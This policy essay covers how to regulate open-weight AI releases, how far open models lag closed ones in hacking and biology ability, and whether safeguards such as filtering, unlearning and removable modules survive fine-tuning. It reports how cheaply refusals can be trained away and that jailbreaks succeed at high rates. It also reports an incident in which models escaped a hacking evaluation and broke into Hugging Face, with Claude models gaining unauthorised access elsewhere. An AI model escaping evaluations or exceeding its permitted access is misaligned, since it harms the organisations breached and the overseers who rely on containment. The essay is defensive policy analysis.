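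It is harder to decide what counts as demonstrated safety. If the law demanded proof of safety, developers of capable models might never be able to provide it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, after extensive testing, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

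Zhang's taxonomy, written as a master's project at Tsinghua University, suggests a more practical standard. Before testing, the evaluator describes the attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. One profile might be a lone biology graduate with $5,000 and six months, and another a state laboratory with a large budget and several years. Setting the profile in advance makes it harder to adjust the question to suit the result, which is also why medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. A law could name the attackers a model must be tested against. The developer would then have to show that those attackers gain little from the model under stated conditions, a narrower claim than that the model is safe. Zhang leaves acceptable levels of risk and the rules for staged release to later work.

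### Duties a law could impose

Legislators could turn these proposals into six duties. The example company, which spent about $4 million on computing to train its 83-billion-weight model, shows what a small team would have to do to meet each one.

#### Testing an altered copy

The developer would fine-tune a copy of the model to stop refusing and to improve its dangerous skills, then test that copy. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack with thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars in computing. Designing a good test is harder, because the results depend on the training data and settings, and people can also alter a model by merging it with another or deleting some of its weights. Two research groups have published toolkits, but neither covers the full range of attacks. A small team may also lack experts who can judge whether an answer about a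 virus would work, or a safe way to handle the material.

OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss in 2025. Casper and colleagues found no mention of one in the documentation for nine other widely downloaded families of open-weight language models as of October that year, though some developers may have tested without reporting it. Thinking Machines has since fine-tuned Inkling to comply with harmful requests and concluded that the altered copy was no more dangerous than existing open models. That comparison is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer relies on it, the least careful developer's models become the baseline for everyone else's.

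Governments can do some of the testing. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, evaluated GLM-5.2's abilities and its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It warned that people who run the model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks. A government test for open releases would therefore need to include fine-tuning and take place before the weights are published.

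#### Releasing in stages

The example company would have to offer its model through a server before publishing the files. Running it on an eight-chip server for two weeks would cost about $8,000, at $3 an hour per chip. The company would also need staff to choose the early users, watch for misuse and respond to it, which would probably cost more than the chips. It could pay a hosting business to do some of this.

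Z.AI has released a model this way, and Moonshot also sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it. Casper and colleagues examined ten language model reports in 2025 and found no mention of staged release, so the practice seems to have spread recently. They also discuss more technical options, such as keeping part of a model on the developer's server or encrypting the model, but none of these yet looks practical for a large model. Existing methods for running an encrypted model, for instance, can handle only tens of millions of weights.

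#### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove documents about dangerous subjects before training, hoping the model never learns what they contain. One research team did this with less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model. The same share would cost the example company under $40,000. The filter also removed many harmless documents. How well the method withstands determined fine-tuning is a separate question.

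Six of the ten model families that Casper and colleagues examined came with at least a brief account of safety filtering or similar work on the data, though some of the accounts concerned later stages of training. A legal duty to filter training data would suit developers that train from scratch. A start-up that builds on Qwen can't filter the data Alibaba used, so the law could require it to filter only the data it adds. Filtering out hacking material would also remove material that defenders need. Z.AI instead added data when training GLM-5.3 to make it better at finding security flaws.

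#### Documentation

The developer would publish what it tested, which attackers it considered, how it altered the model and what it found, leaving out details that would help someone repeat an attack. The developer of a derived model would also name the original model. Once the testing is done, publishing this would mostly take staff time. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) offers a free template for a company's safety framework, based mainly on the EU's code of practice and partly on California's law. METR warns that filling it in may not be enough to comply with either.

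Large developers don't always document their models well. Inkling has 975 billion weights, uses 41 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. Training took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by the rule of thumb, slightly more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In *Inkling*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than he expected from an American laboratory, and the card's account of the training data even shorter. The developer had paid for four outside organisations to test the model, so it could easily have afforded to write more.

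#### A contact point and an incident log

Someone who finds a dangerous flaw needs to know whom to tell. The example company would need a public address, a person who reads the messages and a record of how it responded. Thinking Machines' *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains how to report security problems to the company and under what terms it considers research authorised. A similar policy could cover dangerous model behaviour.

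Developers can't track every copy of a model, so the law shouldn't require them to. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for indirect signs, such as the ways people abuse comparable closed models, or altered copies on public sites. Researchers are also developing ways to tell from a model's weights which model it came from. But applying current methods to all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, far more than a small team could manage. A more realistic duty is to investigate credible reports and warn the authorities, the hosting sites and known users.

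#### Not publishing above a danger line

If a model crosses a red line in testing, the developer would have to keep the weights private. The example company could then lose most of the benefit of its $4 million investment, although it could still use the model in client work or sell monitored access. It might also retrain the model to reduce the dangerous ability and test it again, much as Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits.

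Developers have delayed releases more readily than they have cancelled them. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025 for further safety tests and published gpt-oss the following month. Companies would find the duty to refuse release the hardest to accept voluntarily, because if one holds back a popular model, a competitor may publish a similar one. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons, while DeepSeek published a model with better general benchmark scores and few constraints. General benchmarks don't show whether DeepSeek's model was equally useful for weapons, which is one reason to give both models the same specialised tests.

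### Would small developers stop publishing?

Opponents of stricter duties fear that small developers would give up on open releases. For the example company, filtering the data and running a server for two weeks would cost less than $50,000 in computing, a little over 1 percent of the cost of training. Staff time would raise the total, but probably not enough to stop a company that had already spent $4 million. Full testing by outside experts, at the illustrative price of $1 million used earlier, is more likely to deter small developers.

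A law can avoid imposing the full cost of testing on every developer. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) propose starting with a cheap test and moving to an expensive one only if the first shows signs of danger or gives an unclear answer. Several of them work at the EU's AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity. In their hacking example, the simplest test shows a model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. If the model can't exploit the flaw even with that help, it is unlikely to break into real software. If it succeeds, the evaluator moves to a more realistic test and, if necessary, to a large and costly set of real vulnerabilities. For an open release, the cheap test should use the altered copy, since the original might fail only because it refuses.

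Mougan and colleagues would also consider the developer's size when setting the burden. Size is a sensible basis for setting deadlines, paperwork and who pays, but a dangerous model is no safer because a small company made it. If the example company's model succeeds at the early tests, it would be better for the government to pay for the later ones or run them itself than to waive them. The government would also have to finish promptly, because a small company can't wait a year to release a model that will be out of date in six months.

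People who make derived models need different treatment, since many couldn't afford these duties and few of their models would justify the effort. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after a material change in the training data, methods, tools or form of release. A law could require new tests only after changes that are meant or likely to improve a risky skill. It couldn't safely exempt all fine-tuning, since Z.AI more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploit score without training a new base model.

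Some small developers would still stop publishing. A company might decide against training an open model if it feared losing $4 million to a failed test at the end. Testing partly trained versions would reduce that risk, because the company could change course before spending the whole budget. The remaining losses would fall mostly on developers whose models show real signs of danger, and supporters of stricter duties think those releases are the ones worth preventing.

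## How dangerous a model some months behind the frontier can be

Opponents of new duties say that a model behind the frontier adds little danger because better ones already exist. People who want testing or stricter duties reply that danger depends on what a model can do. If the best closed model could break into a company's network in spring, an open-weight model that matches it in autumn can do the same, even if the leading models have improved since. Both claims can be true of the same model, because opponents compare it with other models and their critics compare it with the defences an attacker would have to get past.

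### What one release adds

The usual name for the opponents' measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. The standard way to estimate it comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who published it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* in 2024. Suppose the worry is that a ransomware gang will use an open-weight model to break into hospitals. An analyst would take six steps:

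1. Identify the threat: who the attackers are, what they want and how the model would help them.
2. Estimate the existing risk, since gangs already break into hospitals without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as software updates and backups.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, by comparing a gang that has it with one that has only search engines, ordinary hacking tools and closed models.
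5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition. Hospitals might use the same model to find their own flaws first.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, so that others can challenge them.

Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse against these steps and found the research too incomplete to show how much open models added to the risk. The models in those studies were far weaker than today's, so the method is more useful now than the findings.

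Bengio and colleagues are somewhat cautious about marginal risk in the *International AI Safety Report*. In Zhang's summary of their view, assessments of it can mislead because people have to agree on what to compare the model with and often can't.

GLM-5.3, the Z.AI model with the unexpectedly large gain in hacking ability, is a good example. The best closed models are better hackers, so next to them it seems to add nothing. But a criminal can't easily use a closed model for this. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Compared with what a criminal can actually get, GLM-5.3 may add a great deal. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI,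 but US government testers had a similar experience with the previous version. GLM-5.2 turned down most openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks they set it, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

Another weakness of the method is that many small increases can add up to a large one. The best open-weight score on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, more than doubled between mid-June and mid-August. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent and Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. GLM-5.3 then scored a reported 54 percent. That 22-point jump was hard to miss. But six releases that added five points each would also have raised the score from 24 to 54 percent, and a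 reviewer who compared each model only with the one before might have approved all six.

A reviewer can avoid this by comparing every release with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without any AI model. California's definition of catastrophic risk takes a similar approach, because it disregards help from other AI models. But a reviewer using a fixed baseline will eventually flag nearly every new model, including some that would be pointless to block because equally capable ones are already public. An agency needs to measure both the total risk above the fixed baseline, to see whether the danger is growing, and the risk a release adds to that from models already public, to see whether blocking it would do any good.

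### The lag in months

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most detailed measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. It gives both the same tests, finds the closed model that each open model matches, and counts the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes two kinds of test.

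One test is a set of 70 short tasks. The easiest need only a general technical background, and the hardest usually need more than ten years of experience in the field. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

The other is a simulated attack. In the main simulation, called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to improve their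 performance.

Together, these results give the range of four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025 gave a range of six to ten months.

Other organisations have measured the lag in other ways. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into an index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on its hacking index in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. For general ability, the lag tends to be shorter:

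| Who measured it, and when | What they measured | Lag of a leading open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, as Raschka does, and puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind. CAISI used its own tests and found that GLM-5.2 performed as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

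Open models tend to look closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI found GLM-5.2 14 points behind Claude Mythos Preview. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it was 38 points behind. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so Raschka's estimate of three months probably understates how far open models lag in real ability.

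A lag in months also doesn't show how much models improve in that time. The four-month lag Epoch AI found amounted to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When the leading models improve suddenly, a model that stays four months behind can be much weaker than they are, then become much more dangerous when it makes the same jump. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would soon repeat the largest recent jump, which had come in April.

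### Did open models catch up with Claude Mythos Preview?

That jump was partly due to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, to use in securing their software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's main worry was the model's ability to turn flaws into working exploits and combine them into a complete attack, rather than its skill at finding flaws.

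If open models are four to seven months behind, one should have reached this level between 7 August and 7 November.

By June, some people thought GLM-5.2 had caught up with Mythos, but it was still far behind at exploiting bugs, which is more worrying than finding them. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, and took this as an early sign that restricting Mythos hadn't slowed adversaries. On ExploitBench, however, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21 percent and Mythos Preview 57 percent.

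The Last Ones shows a similar gap. Mythos Preview had two versions. According to Epoch AI, the early one was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and the Glasswing organisations received a much stronger one. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the figures for the early version, and Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, gives those for the newer one.

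| Model | Weights | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | – | 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Open | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Open | 17 | 1 |

Kimi K3 was closer but still clearly weaker. It also never gained full control of the target on ExploitBench, while the leading closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

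GLM-5.3 is a much stronger candidate. Its reported ExploitBench score of 54 percent is close to the 57 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although different testers can get slightly different scores. Japan's AI Safety Institute separately found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). By 29 September, Fasano and colleagues thought that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived.

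Other results are less clear. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but behind the leading models. If Epoch AI's estimated lag of six to seven months is counted from GLM-5.3's launch in August, the model would be level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 probably matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits but not at carrying out a long attack.

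Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have closed the rest of the gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with Claude Mythos 5, the closed frontier model of June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. The two models did about equally well, and neither could complete AISI's hardest network. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, three days before the end of the predicted period, and AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held.

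Moonshot deliberately weakened the model's ability to write exploits, yet the model still succeeded. This suggests that the weakening did little to reduce its skill at moving through a network once inside, or that what remained was enough. A legal test for open models should therefore cover whole attacks as well as exploit writing.

The evidence from hacking counts against the claim that a trailing model is harmless because better ones exist. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release in April, and by November anyone could download a model of roughly that ability. The delay was still useful, because the Glasswing organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. How much safer that made everyone else depends on how many of those flaws the software's owners have fixed.

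### Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders

The tests leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. In The Last Ones, nobody monitors the network, the model isn't penalized for triggering alerts, and the designers have made sure that a successful attack is possible. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests, based on Kimi K3's ExploitBench results, that alarm over open models may exceed the threat. That was a fair reading of the evidence on Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have since made it less convincing.

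An attacker can try many times, so the cost of each attempt matters as well as the model's skill. A cheap, unreliable model can therefore be more useful to a criminal than the difference in average scores suggests. If a model has a one in ten chance of taking over a network, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. At $46 each, 20 attempts would cost $920. The 88 percent figure is only an illustration, because Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to over 40 percent, and a real company might notice the first failure and close the security gap.

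#### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known break-in by AI models in 2026, the July attack on Hugging Face, involved closed models from OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the models escaped from their hacking evaluation through a previously unknown software flaw. METR later found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

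Keeping the weights private didn't prevent this, but it let OpenAI investigate what its models had done and change how it ran them. If a stranger's copy of an open model did the same, there might be nobody to investigate or to change how the model was run.

The incident shows that AI agents can break into a real technology company, which no simulation can prove. If open models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, some with similar skills could be public between late November 2026 and late February 2027. They could take longer to appear, because a laboratory may test models that are more capable than any on the market. Even once they are public, few attackers could afford to run hundreds of agents at once.

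Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's defenders, so they turned to open ones. This is a reason to keep good open models available, but not necessarily to publish the models that are best at writing exploits, because reading attack logs mostly requires a model that won't refuse. Developers of closed models could solve part of the problem by approving defenders in advance, but a company that hasn't applied before an attack may not be able to wait for approval.

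#### Finding flaws and fixing them

Attackers and defenders can both use a model that finds software flaws. eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Many such projects are maintained by volunteers who can't afford an expert review, so they may benefit more from a cheap open model than a bank would.

But a flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix, and publishing a fix can help attackers. Mozilla publishes changes to the code of its Firefox browser before the next update reaches users. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla could shorten the delay, but a hospital with old equipment may take months to install an update, and some devices never receive one.

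Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to guard against all of them, and that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to fully trust on important systems. He cites an early poll in which experts tended to think AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term. In June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned of faster and more sophisticated attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these abilities away from criminals.

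Records of real attacks don't settle how dangerous a model some months behind the frontier can be. Bengio and colleagues note that criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in cyberattacks, but this evidence comes largely from AI companies, which can monitor how people use their services. Nobody has comparable records for models that run on private machines. If few known attacks involve open models, that may be because such attacks are rare or because investigators can't tell when an open model was used.

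Wide access probably helps attackers more for now, mainly against organisations that are slow to update. In the long run it could help defenders more, by letting them find and fix old flaws faster than new ones appear. The months between the release of a closed model and its open equivalent are valuable because they let defenders start first.

### Biology

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, is still one of the most thorough public attempts to find out how dangerous an open model could become. Before publishing the weights, Wallace and colleagues acted as a skilled, well-funded attacker would. They trained away the model's refusals, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks related to creating biological threats, for which it could search the web, and on practice hacking challenges. They then compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed model o3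 and with other open-weight models.

Overall, the altered model remained weaker than o3, which was below the level that OpenAI classed as high risk in either field. Compared with other open models, it might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it didn't advance the frontier much, and OpenAI published the weights.

The gap in biology was small, though. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the practical skills that scientists often learn by doing. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

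OpenAI reasonably judged the release by its marginal risk, which was small because similar models were already public. The absolute risk is less comforting, because by August 2025 developers had published several models that answered practical biology questions nearly as well as an expert. A written test can't show that a beginner with a model's help could do the laboratory work, but these results suggest that missing knowledge was becoming less of an obstacle.

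Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. If open models trail by about half a year, the best of them probably reached a similar level during 2026, and their users can remove the safeguards. This estimate is based on general ability. AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other fields, and nobody seems to have measured the lag in biology as carefully.

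Newer biology tests of open models are suggestive but limited. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which concerned knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models. But CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how much it wrote, not whether the answers were correct. A model that gives detailed but wrong instructions could look dangerous on such a test and still be of little use to an attacker.

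A head start helps defenders much less in biology than in computing. A software company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of machines at almost no cost. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was a record, and most of the world waited longer for a dose. A head start of four to seven months is enough to fix a good deal of software and to tighten the screening of DNA orders, but not to develop, make and distribute a vaccine against a new disease.

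Attackers are slower in biology too, because they need materials, equipment and practical skill. A failed experiment costs far more than $46 and can kill the person who runs it. A biological attack with an open model's help is therefore much less likely than a cyberattack, but it could be far worse, and society would have little chance to learn from smaller attacks first.

If a regulator could require only one specialised test before each open release, a biology test would be a better choice than a hacking test. The evidence that trailing models are dangerous is stronger for hacking, where testers have watched them take over simulated networks. But people can repair much of the damage from a cyberattack, and defenders can use the same models.

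## Whether safeguards survive once the weights are public

If a biology test shows that a model could help someone make a weapon, its developer will probably want to fix the problem and publish the weights anyway. A legal duty to make models safe before release assumes that the fix will last. The usual fix is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can remove trained refusals cheaply. Hugging Face hosts thousands of open models without their refusals, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

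To make safeguards last longer, researchers have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data, training models to resist later changes, and confining dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete before release. These methods have improved since 2025, but nobody has shown that any of them would stop a determined person with suitable data and a modest budget.

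### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

EleutherAI argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that a model with no knowledge of a dangerous subject is of little help even after someone has removed all its refusals. In the paper of the same name, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers first searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the total. In the milder one, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones.

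The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. They did much worse on questions about biology related to weapons, and no better than guessing on the harder form of that test.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps (small updates of the weights) on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid the main rival safeguard. Customers who fine-tune a filtered model are therefore less likely to make it less safe by accident.

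But 300 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that someone with suitable data could reverse the filter's effect for less than $100. Retraining the example company's 83-billion-weight model on the same amount of text would cost about $130 at the chip speed and price used earlier, though a larger model might need more text.

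Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of about 24,000 documents on related but fairly harmless subjects. Its makers spent more than $200,000 on it and the accompanying datasets and tests. Text that teaches real weapons work could be harder to gather, but nobody knows how much an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

Where the missing data is public, this obstacle mostly disappears. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models widely, and developers usually publish the weights. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights and left out viral proteins. The larger models became clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but their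 predictions for other proteins changed little. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost ability, for less than $80 even in the largest model. The tests measured only predictive skill and didn't assess whether anyone could use the models to cause harm. The researchers conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or to the most sensitive data may also be necessary.

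#### When the user supplies the missing information

A model can also answer questions about a subject it never learned if someone gives it a document to read. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract with the question. Another method, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful subjects, did prevent the model from using the abstract. No combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

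This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it. But many models can now search the web for a beginner who may not know what to look for. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, so a model that knows the subject may also search better than one that doesn't. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this on large models.

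#### Which dangers filtering suits

Filtering seems to work best on knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable part of the training text. It does much less to prevent general behaviour, such as insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can behave badly without precise facts.

Hacking is a harder case for data filtering than biology, because defenders need much of the same knowledge and a lot of it is ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the field's unsolved problems. Filtering the original data also does not affect skills that a developer adds later, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

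#### Finer filters and larger models

A filter that drops whole documents loses a lot of harmless text and misses dangerous passages in mostly harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to be dangerous. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing.

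The researchers also tested whether a model can refuse questions on a subject it doesn't recognise. After the same refusal training, the model with the finest filter refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and still answered other questions normally. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training.

Both this study and the one on proteins found that filtering removes more ability from larger models. The retraining needed to restore that ability, as a share of the original training, fell with model size in Rathi and Radford's tests but rose in Maiwald and colleagues'. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more data, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount.

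Neither result can safely be extended to a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. The models in *Deep Ignorance* each took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than a two-hundredth of what the example company used. Casper and colleagues report that a form of filtering was ineffective in a real product, gpt-oss. They add that developers seldom publish enough about their filters to show why some work and others fail.

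### Training a model to resist change

Other researchers try to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model and adjusts the weights so that the attack makes less progress. In another, usually called unlearning, the developer trains the model so that its internal activity is close to random noise when a dangerous subject comes up.

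Neither has held up well. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. They tried nine kinds of alteration with many settings, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test. At least one attack succeeded against each model. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests, all 21 reached more than 0.74.

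Unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. Tse and colleagues note that people have broken leading methods by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Inventors of new defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, independent testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps, and the defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

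Starting earlier seems to help. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression during the original training, again using medicine as the stand-in. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the filtered-out medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text it took for the model to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. A model with one billion weights needed 20 times as much as one trained with filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, and general ability suffered little, although the model got somewhat worse at biology.

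Even with a twentyfold increase, however, the attack was still small. The protected model needed about 2 million tokens of medical text, roughly as much as 15 novels. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a single chip could do that training in about 13 seconds. When the researchers continued the attack, the model's results on medical questions fell back to those of a model with word-level filtering.

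### Confining dangerous knowledge to a removable part

Modular training is one of the new training methods that Amodei mentioned in his July post for Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a project of the company AE Studio and Anthropic, describes adding small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. Training on virology papers, for instance, always changes the virology module but changes the shared part of the model only some of the time. Most of what the model learns about virology should then end up in that module, which the developer can later delete while leaving the rest of the model in place.

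The researchers built a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering out the subject before training. Deletion also withstood fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge about as well as filtering did, and much better than unlearning did. The results held in models with up to 5 billion weights. But the simulated attacker had only about 500,000 tokens of text, and the researchers expect that someone with much more data or computing power could recover part of the missing ability.

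The method also works better with incomplete labels, which matters because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. When the researchers labelled only half the data, the filtered model still had as much knowledge of the forbidden subjects as a normal model trained with 85 percent of the computing power, compared with 60 percent for the modular model. This is a clear improvement, but it also means much of the knowledge had ended up in the shared part.

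For open releases, the main advantage of modules over filtering is commercial. Suppose the example company wants to sell a version with full virology knowledge to vetted laboratories and publish a version without it. Filtering would require two training runs at about $4 million each. With modules, the company could train once, delete the virology module from the public files and keep the complete model on its own servers. It would then have to protect the complete model from theft.

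Companies may not be able to use the method this way for a long time. Roland and colleagues don't know whether it works at the scale of leading models, or whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They measured how well the models predicted text, which is only indirect evidence of what someone could do with them. Subjects that overlap heavily, such as attacking and defending computers, may be impossible to separate cleanly. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used the method in any of its products and is unsure whether it ever will.

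A practical drawback of filtering, suppression during training and removable modules is that a developer has to use them from the start. Moonshot reused Kimi K3's base for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and would have had to train a new base to use any of these methods.

### What a regulator would need to measure

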